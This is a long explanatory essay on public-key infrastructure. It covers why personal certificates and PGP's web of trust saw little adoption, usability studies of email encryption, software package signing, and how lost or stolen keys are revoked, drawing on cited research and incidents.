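In the late 1990s, companies selling public-key infrastructure expected ordinary people to hold personal certificates and use them to sign contracts, log in to websites and encrypt email. *Conventional Public Key Infrastructure* (Clarke, 2000) reconstructs their reasoning. Customers in a physical shop can see whom they are dealing with, but online customers cannot, so online trade would need another basis for trust. The industry assumed that both buyers and sellers would therefore have to prove their identity. Clarke calls this assumption a leap, since people had always bought most things more or less anonymously.

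*Ten Risks of PKI* (Ellison and Schneier, 2000) noted that a certificate costs almost nothing to make, so selling one to every internet user for $5 a year would be very lucrative. In 1999 the research firm Datamonitor forecast that revenues for the whole PKI market would reach $1.4 billion by 2003. But *Why have public key infrastructures failed so far?* (Lopez, Oppliger and Pernul, 2005) reported that only a few companies were making a profit from PKI by 2005.

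### A certificate for a directory that nobody built

X.509, the dominant certificate format, appeared in 1988 as part of X.500, a plan for a worldwide directory run by the telephone monopolies. The directory was to be a tree, and each entry's name, called a "distinguished name", was the path leading to it. In Gutmann's example, the path runs from New Zealand to the University of Auckland, then to the computer science department, then to one person.

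The designers needed to control access to the directory, and digital signatures were one way to do it. Each branch would have its own certificate authority to certify the keys of the people on that branch. The first version of the certificate therefore held little more than the issuer's path, the holder's path, two dates and a public key. It did not record what the key was for, because the key had only one use.

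Nobody seriously deployed such a directory. Companies did not want to publish their internal structure, which would have helped headhunters. When the web created a demand for certificates in the 1990s, X.509 was the available format, and version 3, finished in 1997, added optional fields for other uses. The distinguished names stayed, although there was no directory for them to point to. Gutmann once found a set of certificates that appeared to come from Sweden because an administrator had copied the formula for the name from elsewhere.

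### Four faults in the design

A name is a poor way to identify one person, as the "Which John Smith?" problem shows. Ellison and Schneier thought a directory of names and keys might have worked for one university department in 1976, but not for the whole internet.

The authority also has to establish which John Smith is applying. Ellison and Schneier describe a credit bureau that planned to sell certificates and check applicants online against its database. Such a check needs a secret that only the applicant and the bureau know, and the bureau had none because it sold its information to others.

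Knowing who someone is also does not establish what they are allowed to do. Hotels, as Gutmann points out in *Everything you Never Wanted to Know about PKI*, ask guests for a means of payment and seldom have a security reason to care who they are. A manager can put an employee in charge of purchasing, but a certificate naming that employee does not give them the authority to buy. A supplier who receives the employee's signed order still has to find out whether the company will honour it. Ellison and Schneier complained that some certificate sellers encouraged customers to skip this step and treat a certified name as permission.

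It was also unclear who would pay if a certificate was wrong. An authority that issues a general-purpose certificate cannot know whether people will rely on it for a newsletter or a million-dollar contract, so it cannot estimate its possible losses. Many authorities therefore refused all liability. Gutmann reproduces a certificate from 2000 in which the issuer, AlphaTrust, disclaims liability to everyone except its own members. Some authorities offered warranties, but these may have meant little. *PKI considered harmful* (2008) reproduces a conversation in which a representative of GoDaddy, a large certificate seller, said that the company had never paid out under its warranty and that the warranty was there to make customers feel better about buying. In 2001, Germany instead made authorities liable for their failures. Lopez and colleagues observe that such laws can force an authority to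 buy insurance or hold reserves, which makes certificates more expensive.

Finally, general-purpose certificates did not suit any particular use well. A bank, for example, needs an account number, which a general certificate lacks. To cover many uses, X.509 became so flexible that each group of users had to write its own rules for applying it, and products often failed to work together. At one point, because of a reversed setting, Microsoft's software rejected fields marked as critical if it recognised them and accepted them if it did not. Gutmann reports that other companies then broke their own certificates to match.

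### Who paid and who gained

Lopez and colleagues think the main obstacle was economic. The holder had to buy the certificate, install software, perhaps buy a card reader, and keep a private key safe. Much of the benefit went to the relying party, which learned whom it was dealing with. SET, a system for online card payments, had a similar problem between banks. The customer's bank paid to enrol cardholders and issue their certificates, while the merchant's bank got the benefits. Gutmann lists this as one of the many reasons SET failed.

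Some schemes charged for each use instead. A US government programme set fees of 40 cents to $1.20 each time someone used a certificate, plus up to $18 to issue it. Officials thought this too expensive for ordinary email. Sweden gave citizens free certificates but charged €0.25 for each check that a certificate was still valid. Such fees put the cost on whoever benefits, but they give relying parties a reason to choose another method.

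Even a fair division of costs would not have solved the problem of getting started. Everyone might gain if they all joined together, but nobody has a reason to go first. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certificate costs its holder 20 euros a year in fees and trouble and saves 1 euro a year at each website that accepts it. It is worth having only if the holder uses at least 20 such websites. If accepting certificates costs a website 10,000 euros a year and saves it 2 euros a year for each customer who has one, the website should wait until 5,000 of its customers have certificates.

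People already had methods that worked well enough. *PKI considered harmful* notes that online commerce kept growing using passwords and account numbers. A tax office could give taxpayers certificates for exchanging documents by encrypted email, but it already knows who they are, so a secure website with a login is simpler. The office can end someone's access by closing their account. Similarly, a shop that has to ask a bank whether a customer's certificate is still valid could just ask the bank to approve the payment.

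Paying by card could also be safer for the customer than signing with a certified key. Under the rules for telephone and mail orders, if a cardholder disputed a charge, the merchant had to prove that the cardholder had placed the order. Ellison and Schneier write that under the digital signature laws of Utah and Washington state, the holder of a key certified by an approved authority was responsible for anything signed with it, even if a virus had made the signature.

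### Why websites got certificates

Website certificates spread widely, even though they also use X.509 and their issuers also limited their liability. The faults of the format therefore cannot fully explain why personal certificates failed.

Websites had several advantages over individuals. A web address is already unique worldwide, so nobody has to ask which amazon.com a certificate refers to. A technician at the company installs the certificate once, and it serves every visitor. Visitors do not have to buy or install anything, because their browsers come with the necessary software and a list of accepted authorities. The website pays for the certificate but benefits immediately, since browsers warn visitors about secure pages without a valid one. Gutmann compares this business to a protection racket. One authority told website owners in its advertising that if they failed to renew, their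 visitors would see "multiple, intimidating warning messages".

However, these certificates spread without fully solving the problem they were meant for. In the early 2000s, browsers accepted about a hundred authorities and trusted them all equally, so even the most careless could issue a false certificate for any website. Gutmann also traced the purchase of a $1,500 ticket from United Airlines. The browser showed a reassuring padlock, but the payment details went to itn.net, a company in Palo Alto that the customer had probably never heard of. Browsers did not warn about this because so many shops used outside payment services that the warnings would have been constant.

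### Introductions instead of authorities

PGP, the email encryption program that Phil Zimmermann developed in the early 1990s, used neither the directory nor the paid authorities. Any user can sign another user's key to confirm whose it is, and these signatures form a network called the web of trust.

Hansen gives an example in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack* (2019). Hansen and John Hawley are friends who have met and checked each other's keys. Hawley has done the same with Peter Anvin. If Hansen wants to write to Anvin, he searches a keyserver, a public directory of keys. He may find several under Anvin's name, so he picks the one Hawley has signed.

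This works only if Hansen believes both that the key he has for Hawley is really Hawley's and that Hawley checks other people's keys carefully. *Rethinking OpenPGP PKI and OpenPGP Public Keyserver* stresses this distinction, since a person can have a genuine key and still be a careless introducer. Users of GnuPG, a widely used free version of PGP, decide how far they trust each introducer. By default, GnuPG accepts a stranger's key if the user fully trusts every introducer on a chain leading to it, or if at least three separate chains lead to it (Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, 2011, *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust*). No chain may be longer than five keys.

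The rule gives some protection against Sybil attacks because it counts only introducers whom the user has chosen to trust. But each user has to decide personally which introducers to trust, and can do so sensibly only for people they know or know of.

Measurements show that PGP's web of trust stayed small. In 1996, according to *PGP Web of Trust Statistics*, only about a third of keys had a signature from anyone else, and the largest group in which every key could reach every other through a chain of signatures contained 3,100 keys. Ulrich and colleagues found that the keyservers held 2.7 million keys in December 2009, but only 325,410 valid keys had signed another key or been signed. The largest mutually connected group had grown to about 45,000 keys, which was 14 per cent of the keys in the web and less than 2 per cent of all keys on the servers. *Trust transitivity in social networks*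 (2010) found a core of about 40,000 keys and judged the rest too sparsely connected for trust to pass through it.

These figures count keys rather than people. Some users have several keys, others have abandoned theirs, and unpublished keys are missing. The share of active users in the core may therefore have been higher than 2 per cent.

Even a key in the core might lack a usable chain to another. Average distances between keys there ranged from four to seven steps, while GnuPG allows five. Three quarters of the keys in the core could reach no more than about 30,500 others within that limit. Most had only one or two signatures, too few for three separate introducers. These figures are optimistic, because they hold only if users trust everyone on the chain.

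The core also relied heavily on a few well-connected keys. In *Macro- and micro-structure of trust networks*, Guardiola and Guimerà simulated removing the keys with the most signatures from the 2001 network, and its largest group fell apart faster than that of a comparable random network. Some of the busiest signers in the 2009 data were organisations acting much like certificate authorities, including the German publisher Heise, which had signed 23,813 keys. Ulrich and colleagues advised newcomers to get a signature from such an organisation, even though the system was meant as an alternative to certificate authorities.

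PGP required no fee or global name, but collecting many signatures still took effort. Users met at "key-signing parties" to check each other's identity documents. In 2006, 154 people joined such a party at a conference of Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system. A well-known member presented an official-looking document from the Transnational Republic, a fictional state. Wolf and González Quiroga (2018), in *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust*, conclude that people in so large a group only glance at each document and rely on others to have checked it. Debian then switched to smaller, more relaxed meetings, which produced fewer but more meaningful signatures.

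### The flooding of the keyservers

Users of the web of trust also needed somewhere to publish their signatures. In the early 1990s, PGP's supporters feared that governments would force keyserver operators to replace people's keys, so they decided that keyservers would never delete anything. Servers around the world compared their records, and if one had lost or altered a key, it restored the original from the others.

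The servers also let anyone add a signature to anyone else's key. In June 2019 an unknown attacker used this to attach nearly 150,000 signatures to Hansen's key. Gillmor reports in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* (2019) that his own key received about 55,000, which brought it to 17 megabytes. GnuPG became almost unusable when handling such a key. Checking one of Gillmor's software signatures took 145 seconds of computing time, compared with less than one normally. Hansen feared that an attacker would do the same to the keys that Linux systems use to check their updates, which would stop those systems from installing security fixes.

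Developers had known about the weakness for more than a decade, but the server software had started as a demonstration for a doctoral thesis, and nobody felt qualified to overhaul it. No central body could make the operators upgrade, because the designers had deliberately avoided creating one. Neal (2019), a developer of another PGP program, agreed that preventing the attack would require redesigning the system.

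Hansen told high-risk users to stop using the old network and recommended a new server, keys.openpgp.org. It resists flooding by leaving out other people's signatures, which made up the web of trust, and it shows an email address only after its owner has agreed. Another replacement, Web Key Directory, lets the organisation behind an email address publish its users' keys on its website. It sends the keys over HTTPS, as upb-syssec's *Bachelor's Thesis* describes, so PGP users who find keys this way rely on website certificates and therefore on the authorities that the web of trust was supposed to replace.

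### Certificates for permissions

*Response To "Ten Risks Of PKI"* argues that Ellison and Schneier were right to say PKI had been oversold but had offered no alternative. Ellison had been working on one since the mid-1990s, SPKI, the design that lets an issuer write a permission into a certificate. Ron Rivest and Butler Lampson were developing a similar system called SDSI, and the two projects merged.

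SPKI/SDSI identifies people by their public keys instead of worldwide names, since no two people should ever have the same key. Names are only local labels, like the entries in a phone's contact list. A hospital can call one key "Dr Rossi", and a pharmacy can refer to "the hospital's Dr Rossi" even if other doctors share that name. If the pharmacy needs to know only that the signer is a doctor, the certificate can state that and leave out the name. In another of Clarke's examples, a certificate shows that its holder may make purchases of up to $10,000 for a company. A person can also use different keys for different purposes, which makes it harder for others to combine the records.

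SPKI addresses the objections about names and permissions, and it lets each application define the certificate it needs. Yet Lopez and colleagues reported in 2005 that industry had not adopted it. They did not investigate why, but there are possible economic reasons. SPKI was as hard to get started as X.509, and software and card makers already supported X.509. Gutmann advised people who had to use X.509 to treat it as a container and put whatever they needed inside.

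SPKI also left little for a certificate company to sell. The natural issuer of a permission is whoever controls the thing it covers, so a bank would issue certificates for its own accounts. Ellison and Schneier observed that sellers disliked such arrangements because it is harder to charge for each certificate when customers make their own. The bank could instead keep permissions in its own database and check them whenever a customer logged in. A signed permission is most useful when someone has to show it to a stranger or pass part of it on to someone else, and few people needed to do either in 2000.

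### Where the original design worked

Some organisations used PKI successfully, and its critics largely accepted this. Clarke thought it could work inside a stable hierarchy such as a defence agency or a large corporation. Gutmann's examples include SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Its members agree by contract to accept responsibility for any signature made with their keys, and the network admits only those that can afford the risk.

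Closed groups like these avoid most of the faults of public certificates. An employer already knows which John Smith works in accounts and what he may sign. A contract settles who pays for mistakes, and the group can design its certificates for a single purpose. The employer can also solve the economic problem, because it pays for the system, benefits from it and can make everybody join on the same day. Johnson & Johnson had 60,000 users, although cancelling certificates was awkward even there.

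Debian shows that such a group does not need an employer. Its members are volunteers in many countries, and each can upload software that will run on millions of computers. Debian uses the web of trust to check who people are, but a team decides which keys belong to the project's official collection, and only those keys give access. In 2016 that collection had about 1,500 keys, while the public keyservers had more than 4 million.

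These successes suggest that the cryptography and the certificates can work. They are weaker evidence that strangers can trust each other without any earlier relationship, which was the original promise. Clarke argued that people who already know one another can attach keys to their existing relationship and hardly need a conventional PKI. Lopez and colleagues expected certificates to spread in roughly this way, with operating systems such as Windows issuing a key pair whenever an organisation opened an account for someone. The holder would type a password as before and might never notice the certificate.

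## What must a person know and do to use a key safely?

Lopez and colleagues imagined a certificate that its holder would never notice. But people who used PGP or S/MIME (a standard for signing and encrypting email with X.509 certificates) for email in the 1990s had to manage their own keys and know which key did what. A sender signs a message with their own private key but encrypts a message with the recipient's public key, so that only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. To encrypt a message to five people, the sender therefore needs all five recipients' public keys.

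| Task | What the person has to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Create a key pair and, for a certificate, prove their identity to an authority | They may create keys in someone else's name |
| Protect | Choose a strong passphrase and keep strangers and viruses off the computer | A thief can read their mail and sign as them |
| Back up | Copy the private key to somewhere other than the main disk | If the disk fails, old encrypted messages become unreadable for good |
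| Publish | Give out the public key but never the private one | Nobody can write to them in secret, or everybody can read their mail |
| Check other people's keys | Find each correspondent's key and confirm whose it is | They may encrypt a secret for an impostor |
| Notice warnings | Tell a serious warning from a meaningless one | They may ignore an attack or give up over nothing |
| Renew | Replace the certificate before it expires, on every device | Signing stops working |
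| Revoke | Announce that a key is no longer valid | Other people go on trusting a stolen key |

*The Value of User-Visible Internet Cryptography* (2013) counted eight or nine steps to import an S/MIME certificate into a mail program, and someone who reads email on a laptop and a phone has to do this twice. The University of Hohenheim's *User certificates* page tells people renewing a certificate to import the new one, empty two separate settings and then select the new certificate in both. Even when someone installs a certificate correctly, some Android devices have displayed a warning that an unknown third party might be monitoring the network, according to Indiana University's *Known issues with using S/MIME client certificates*.

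### Duties that nobody can enforce

Davis (1996), in *Compliance Defects in Public-Key Cryptography*, argued that such tasks undermine the security of the whole system. The paper defines a compliance defect as a rule that is hard to follow and that nobody can enforce. If a user ignores the rule, nobody can detect the lapse or work out later what damage it did. The paper describes five such defects, which arise at different stages in the life of a key.

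A certificate authority's first difficulty is establishing who is applying. Ideally a member of its staff would meet each applicant and look at a passport, but an authority that hopes to serve a million people cannot meet them all. Users have to make sure the authority's own public key is genuine. No higher authority can vouch for the one at the top, so a careful user would compare its key with an authentic paper copy. Users should also check for revocation every time they rely on a certificate. Davis estimated that checking a signature took about 10 milliseconds and that consulting a distant revocation list often took 100 or more, which gave programmers a reason to skip the revocation check.

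The private key is also hard to protect. Nobody wants to type a passphrase for every message, so the software keeps the key in memory while its owner is logged in, where a virus or a laptop thief can take it. The passphrase may be easy to guess, and no administrator sees it.

Davis compared this with Kerberos, a login system in which a central server holds every user's password. The server can reject weak passwords, require regular changes and issue temporary keys that usually expire after eight hours. A public-key system needs no such server, which makes it cheaper to run centrally, but only because each user takes on the administrator's work. Davis thought that more central staff and servers could in principle fix the problems of issuing and revoking certificates, but fixing the other three defects depended on users' cooperation.

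The paper proposed giving key pairs only to servers and trained administrators and letting everyone else keep using passwords. The drawback is that the central server must always be running and could read all the traffic. Davis had no experiment showing how ordinary people handled key pairs, and based the prediction that they would neglect their duties on Ross Anderson's case studies of financial institutions, where programmers and users had failed at simpler duties.

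### What happened when people tried

Three years later, *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) reported the first formal experiment. It tested PGP 5.0 because the program's interface was good by the usual standards of consumer software. The 12 participants were experienced email users with at least some college education, but none could explain the difference between public-key and private-key cryptography. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a secret itinerary to five colleagues in a signed and encrypted email. They had the manuals and could email questions to the colleagues, who were played by the researchers.

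Four of the 12 succeeded, two of them only after fairly explicit hints. Three sent the secret without encrypting it. Two of these noticed at once, but the third seemed to think the software had encrypted the message automatically. Another participant forgot her passphrase during the session and had to make a new key pair.

Eleven participants worked out how to encrypt a message, but seven used only their own public keys, so their colleagues could not read it. One participant generated a key pair for each colleague and encrypted the message with those keys.

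Participants did no better on the less frequent tasks. Whitten and Tygar asked three of the most successful participants to prepare a revocation certificate in case they later lost their passphrase. One made a test key and revoked that. Another revoked the key she was using and then wrote that she didn't know what to do next. The third ignored the request. Of the eight people who obtained their colleagues' keys, only three wondered aloud whether the keys were genuine, and none used the ratings PGP displayed to help them decide.

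In *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (2015), Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues repeated the exercise with Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail. They recruited ten pairs of friends, all university students with Gmail accounts. One friend had to send tax information in an encrypted message, and the other had to reply with an encrypted code. Only one pair finished, taking the full 45 minutes, and it was the only pair in which someone had studied public-key cryptography before. Mailvelope scored 34.5 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire.

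In seven of the ten pairs, including the successful one, a participant encrypted a message with their own public key. One participant sent his private key and its password to a friend to help the friend read a message. Two recipients did not know what the block of scrambled text was or that they needed to install anything. One participant said of the task, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called."

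Both studies were small and tested beginners in a single session. People with a week to practise and an experienced friend might do better. But the participants were told to keep trying, and several told Ruoti and colleagues that they would have stopped much sooner at home.

### The wrong picture of a key

The most common mistake was the same in 1999 and 2015, although the software was different. In their review of PGP, Whitten and Tygar suggested that people expect a cryptographic key to both lock and unlock, as a door key does. Someone who thinks this way will naturally lock a message with their own key and may expect the recipient to need a copy of it. The participant who sent his friend a private key was following the same logic.

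Software cannot easily catch this error, because encrypting a file with one's own public key is also a sensible way to store private notes. Whitten and Tygar called this problem a lack of feedback, since the right settings depend on what the user wants, and only the user knows that. The mistake may also be impossible to undo, because once a secret has gone out unencrypted, even briefly, its owner can never be sure that nobody read it.

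People also have little reason to correct their understanding of how a key works. Their main goal is to send an email, and security is secondary at best, so they put off learning about it or assume that it is working. Whitten and Tygar gave their participants a secret to protect, but in daily life the sender has to think of the danger first.

### Twenty-seven years of email at one university

*27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (Stransky, Wiese and colleagues, 2022) measured how often people encrypt email when nobody asks them to, which laboratory tests cannot show. It used records of 81.6 million emails and 37,089 users at a large university. Only 5.46 per cent of the users had ever used S/MIME or PGP, and they were six times as likely to use S/MIME as PGP. Of all the emails, 2.8 per cent were signed and 0.06 per cent were encrypted.

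The gap between signing and encrypting probably exists partly because encrypting requires a key from each recipient, while signing requires only the sender's own key. A mail program can also sign everything by default.

That cannot be the whole explanation. Stransky and colleagues found that S/MIME users who had already exchanged certificates, and so had done most of the difficult work, still encrypted on average only 3.36 per cent of the emails between them. People who used more than one mail program signed and encrypted less, perhaps because they had to copy their private key to each device and keep the copies current.

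Stransky and colleagues conclude that key management causes trouble even for people who have already set up encryption. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that senders do not think most university email is worth encrypting. Email records do not show which messages senders would have liked to protect.

Öndarö, Kaspereit and colleagues (2025), in *S/MINE*, collected 38 million certificates suitable for S/MIME from public address books, so a shortage of certificates is not the obstacle. Only about 20 per cent came from publicly trusted authorities, according to the minutes of a meeting where the researchers presented their work (Davidson, 2026, *Minutes of SMCWG December 3, 2025*). They also reported that keys shared by more than one certificate had often been in use for about six years. S/MIME certificates usually last one to three years, so some holders evidently keep the old key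 when they renew.

### Programmers make the same mistakes

Programmers also struggle to use keys safely, which suggests that beginners' ignorance is not the main problem. Many programmers sign the software packages they publish so that others can check where a package came from. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public library of Python software, accepted PGP signatures until May 2023. *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) reports that PyPI's administrators found 1,069 different keys among the signatures from the previous three years. About 30 per cent of the keys were missing from the major keyservers, and many of the rest had expired or had never been properly tied to an identity. Only 36 per cent could be meaningfully verified. Just 0.3 per cent of the files from that period had been signed at all.

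PyPI therefore stopped accepting PGP signatures. In *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, a discussion on the Python project's forum, some developers regretted losing one of the few ways to check who had published a package. But signatures help only if somebody checks them. In *Pre-PEP discussion*, another thread on the forum, a packager for Debian reported just learning that Debian had not been using PGP to verify the source files it received from Python's developers.

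*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compares PyPI with three other registries. Maven Central, which holds Java software, has required PGP signatures since 2005. Docker Hub, which holds packaged applications, offers its own signing tool but doesn't require its use. Hugging Face, which holds AI models, accepts signatures on individual changes and has no policy on signing. The table gives the results for 2023.

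| | Files or changes signed | Signatures that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | 0.1% | 23.9% |

The Maven figure is a little harsh, because 15 per cent of its signatures failed when checked against keys that had since expired, and many of those keys were probably valid on the day of signing. Even if all of them were, about one in eight Maven signatures would still have failed, mostly because the public key was missing or unusable. Of the Maven files with expired keys over the whole period from 2015 to 2023, publishers had signed about a sixth after the key expired. Hugging Face does not publish its users' keys, so Schorlemmer and colleagues could not tell why so many signatures there failed.

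Docker Hub's perfect score partly reflects how the researchers measured it. They counted every signature they found as good because Docker Hub's tool does not let anyone upload a bad one. That restriction is also useful in practice, because any publisher who signs does so correctly.

Good tools did not persuade many people to sign, and Schorlemmer and colleagues found no clear increase in signing after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, one of the largest ever made through a software supplier. Changes by the libraries had more effect. Signing fell on PyPI after a 2018 change removed the features that encouraged it, and rose on Docker Hub after a 2019 redesign showed visitors more about where an application came from. The four libraries differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that policy was the cause. Publishers outside Maven were also about 40 times as likely to sign a file if they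 had signed an earlier version of the same package. Learning to sign may be the hardest part, though people who sign once may simply care more about security.

Programmers also have trouble keeping private keys private. Ferry and Valadon (2026) report that close to 430,000 unencrypted private keys leaked on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025. They emailed thousands of warnings to the owners of exposed certificates, but many owners were hard to identify or reach. *SoK: Securing Email*, a 2021 survey by Clark, van Oorschot and colleagues, lists PGP's creator, Phil Zimmermann, and Filippo Valsorda among the experts who have abandoned PGP. Valsorda complained about the difficulty of maintaining keys over many years.

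### Better software or fewer tasks?

One response to these failures is to improve the interface. PGP 5.0 had faults that a designer could fix. It reminded users to back up their keys on a separate disk, then suggested saving them in the main PGP folder. It showed the same brief confirmation prompt before deleting a private key, which may be irreplaceable, as before deleting a public key, which the user can usually download again. Nearly all of Ruoti and colleagues' participants wanted step-by-step instructions inside Mailvelope, and the researchers also recommended a simple explanation of public-key cryptography.

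The other response, which follows from Davis, is that most people should not have these tasks at all. User tests give this view some support. *Secure Email* (2021) found that PGP took many configuration steps in most mail programs, and that importing recipients' public keys was especially laborious. FlowCrypt, a browser extension that creates the user's keys and looks up other people's, solved nearly all the problems participants had met. *Why Joanie Can Encrypt* (Koh, Bellovin and Nieh, 2019) describes a system in which the recipient's software encrypts each email after it arrives, so the sender does not need a key. Each device has its own key pair, so users don't have to copy a private key between devices. The system protects stored mail from someone who later breaks into the account, but not from anyone who reads a message in transit.

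These tests are weaker evidence than they may seem. In an earlier experiment, Atwater and colleagues used a mock-up of Mailvelope that created and shared keys automatically, and users liked it. But Ruoti and colleagues question those good results because the recipients' keys were built into the mock-up, so nobody had to wait for a friend to install the software and make a key.

Automation also has to remove the tasks that users find hard. Schorlemmer and colleagues cite two studies that found no significant difference in usability between automatic and manual encryption tools. Pressing a button marked "encrypt" is easy once the right keys are in place. Hiding encryption can also confuse users. According to Ruoti and colleagues, a 2006 pilot study of PGP 9 by Sheng and colleagues found that encryption had become so unobtrusive that users could not tell whether a message had been encrypted.

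The strongest evidence for removing tasks comes from practice. A large recent example is the switch to post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. *They Will See Johnny's Message* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2026) examined 27 combinations of mail program and device. None could create a post-quantum key, so users have to make one with a separate tool and import it. Of the 19 PGP keys the researchers prepared, only three worked for exchanging messages in both of the main groups of software they tested.

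Mail servers can also encrypt the connections between them without any action by the people writing the emails. Park and colleagues found that about 168,000 internet domains could receive mail over a post-quantum connection. Google ran the mail service for about 147,000 of them (87 per cent), so one company's engineers had done the work for most of these domains. This protection is narrower than end-to-end encryption because each mail server along the way can still read the message. It also applies only if the sending server uses post-quantum encryption too, and six of the eight sending services they tested did not.

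The evidence favours removing tasks over explaining them better. Sixteen years of new software did not eliminate the most common beginner's error, and trained programmers who were required to sign still produced many signatures that failed. Docker Hub avoided bad signatures by not leaving the relevant steps to the publisher, but 99 per cent of its files had no signature. Removing tasks makes mistakes less likely, but it doesn't give people a reason to use a key. Publishers on Maven Central signed because its rules required it.

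Clark and colleagues add an obstacle that neither approach would remove. Email companies often want to read incoming messages to filter out spam and malicious attachments, so they have a reason not to offer encryption that would prevent this, even if it became easy to use.

Whoever takes over a task also has to be trustworthy. Docker Hub's users depend on a service that stores and manages the signing material. Python's developers have considered replacing PGP with Sigstore, which spares them from keeping long-lived keys, but the news site LWN notes that it relies on a handful of central providers. Some decisions remain with the user under any design. Software can create, store and renew a key, but it cannot determine which John Smith the user means to write to.

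## How is a lost, stolen or broken key cancelled and replaced?

Larkspur, the company that runs Marta's shopping agent, could have three kinds of problem with its private key. If the disk with the only copy fails, nobody can sign orders with that key, and Larkspur mainly needs a new one. If a thief copies the key, both the thief and Larkspur can sign with it, so every shop has to be told to refuse that key. If mathematicians find a quick way to calculate an algorithm's private keys from its public ones, everyone who uses that algorithm is at risk, and another key of the same kind won't help.

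The damage also depends on what the key was for. According to *Key Management and Certificates*, a set of lecture slides, a signing key needs no backup because making a new one takes about a minute, but a key that decrypts stored files needs one. If a signing key is stolen, people may also doubt documents the owner signed earlier, unless an independent timestamp shows that the signatures predate the theft.

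### Why nobody can take a certificate back

Anyone can store a copy of a certificate, and the authority that issued it cannot delete those copies if the key is lost, stolen or broken. A copy therefore looks valid until its expiry date unless the relying party learns from another source that the certificate has been cancelled. The central directory that Diffie and Hellman imagined would not have had this problem, because its operator could have deleted a bad key.

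Some systems avoid the problem by tying the key to an account. Under SET, the failed scheme for online card payments, a bank could cancel a customer's certificate by cancelling the card. Strangers have no shared account to close, so they need another way to tell each other that a key has been cancelled.

| Method | Who has to be reachable | How old the answer can be | What others learn about the user |
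|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | The authority's download server, once per list | Until the list expires, often a day to a week | The authority sees that someone fetched the list |
| Online check (OCSP) | The authority's server, at each new check | Until the signed answer expires, often several days | The authority sees which website the user is visiting |
| Stapled answer | The authority's server, but only for the website | The same as for an online check | Nothing beyond what the website already sees |
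| Compressed list | The browser maker's update service, in the background | The time since the last update, often hours | Nothing about the websites the user visits |

A shop that downloads a revocation list has to check the authority's signature on it and confirm that it has not expired before looking for Larkspur's certificate. If ten million clients each fetched a one-megabyte list every minute, the authority would have to send more than 150 gigabytes a second, so clients keep each list until it expires. If Larkspur reports a theft ten minutes after a one-hour list comes out, the authority can publish an emergency list at once, but shops that kept the old list may not check for a new one for another 50 minutes.

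An authority can also backdate a cancellation to the time of the theft. A shop that checked the list on Monday and shipped a camera could learn on Friday that the key had been invalid since Sunday. *Key Management and Certificates* reports that standards groups were split about evenly on whether to allow this.

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets software check one certificate without downloading the revocation list. The authority's server sends a signed reply that the certificate is good, revoked or unknown. Even a fast reply can be out of date, because many servers took their answers from the latest revocation list. Gutmann's *How to build a PKI that works* quotes a PKI architect who saw little use in learning within 80 milliseconds that a certificate had been good a week earlier.

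OCSP also created a lot of work for certificate authorities. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, the largest website certificate authority, handled about 340 billion OCSP requests a month at the peak in 2025. Authorities that sell certificates earn nothing for answering these requests, so they have little reason to do it well.

With stapling, the website regularly asks the authority about its own certificate and sends the signed answer to each visitor with the certificate, so the visitor doesn't have to contact the authority. But a thief who impersonates the website can leave the answer out, so the visitor's browser has to know to expect it. A certificate could carry a mark, called "Must Staple", that tells the browser this, but Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* reports that a very small share of subscribers use it. heise online's *Schedule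 published* adds that stapling never caught on with browser makers.

Browser makers instead gather revocations from many authorities, compress them into a list and send it to every copy of the browser, which checks certificates on the user's device. A strongly compressed list can wrongly mark some valid certificates as revoked. Public website certificates appear in transparency logs, which are public and append-only, so the browser maker can find these mistakes in advance and include corrections.

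### What happens when no answer arrives

A browser that gets no answer from the authority's server cannot tell whether the server is down or somebody is blocking the connection. Rejecting the certificate would make thousands of websites unreachable whenever one authority's server failed, so browsers that relied on online checks usually accepted the certificate.

That makes the check useless against an active attacker. To impersonate a website with a stolen key, a thief usually has to get between the visitor and the site, for example by running the wireless network in a café. The thief can then also block the browser's request to the authority, so the browser accepts the stolen key.

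The camera shop is in a better position because someone who steals Larkspur's key can send false orders from anywhere but does not control the shop's connection to the authority. To stop the shop from checking, the thief would have to knock the authority's server offline. Refusing orders it cannot check therefore protects the shop, although it will lose some honest business whenever the server is down.

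Early software often did not check properly whether a key had been revoked. Gutmann describes older versions of Microsoft's browser and mail program that looked for a revocation list for about a minute, then gave up and carried on without it. In 2004, one administrator found that a Microsoft web server was still relying on revocation lists that had expired almost two months before to accept connections.

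For *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (2015), Liu and colleagues scanned the internet 74 times and found that certificate authorities had already revoked 8 per cent of the certificates that websites were presenting. They also tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. Many often failed to check for revocation, and no mobile browser ever did. Chrome's built-in list of revoked certificates covered only 0.35 per cent of all revocations.

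A theft in October 2026 shows that browsers can now react much faster, at least in the worst cases. Somebody had obtained eight private keys belonging to eMudhra, a certificate authority, and could have used them to impersonate any website. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), the person who reported the problem proved it by signing the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each key. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, received the report at 20:06 UTC on 17 October. Jackson writes in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla had blocked the keys by 22:59, and users did not have to restart the browser. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple two days later and Microsoft a day after that.

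Much other software ignores revocation data, so it went on trusting the stolen keys until somebody updated it. The Go programming language and the list of authorities in Ubuntu, a version of Linux, were among the software that needed updates. An agent that calls online services without a browser typically depends on such software, so its developers cannot assume that it gets the same protection as a person using Firefox.

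### Letting certificates expire sooner

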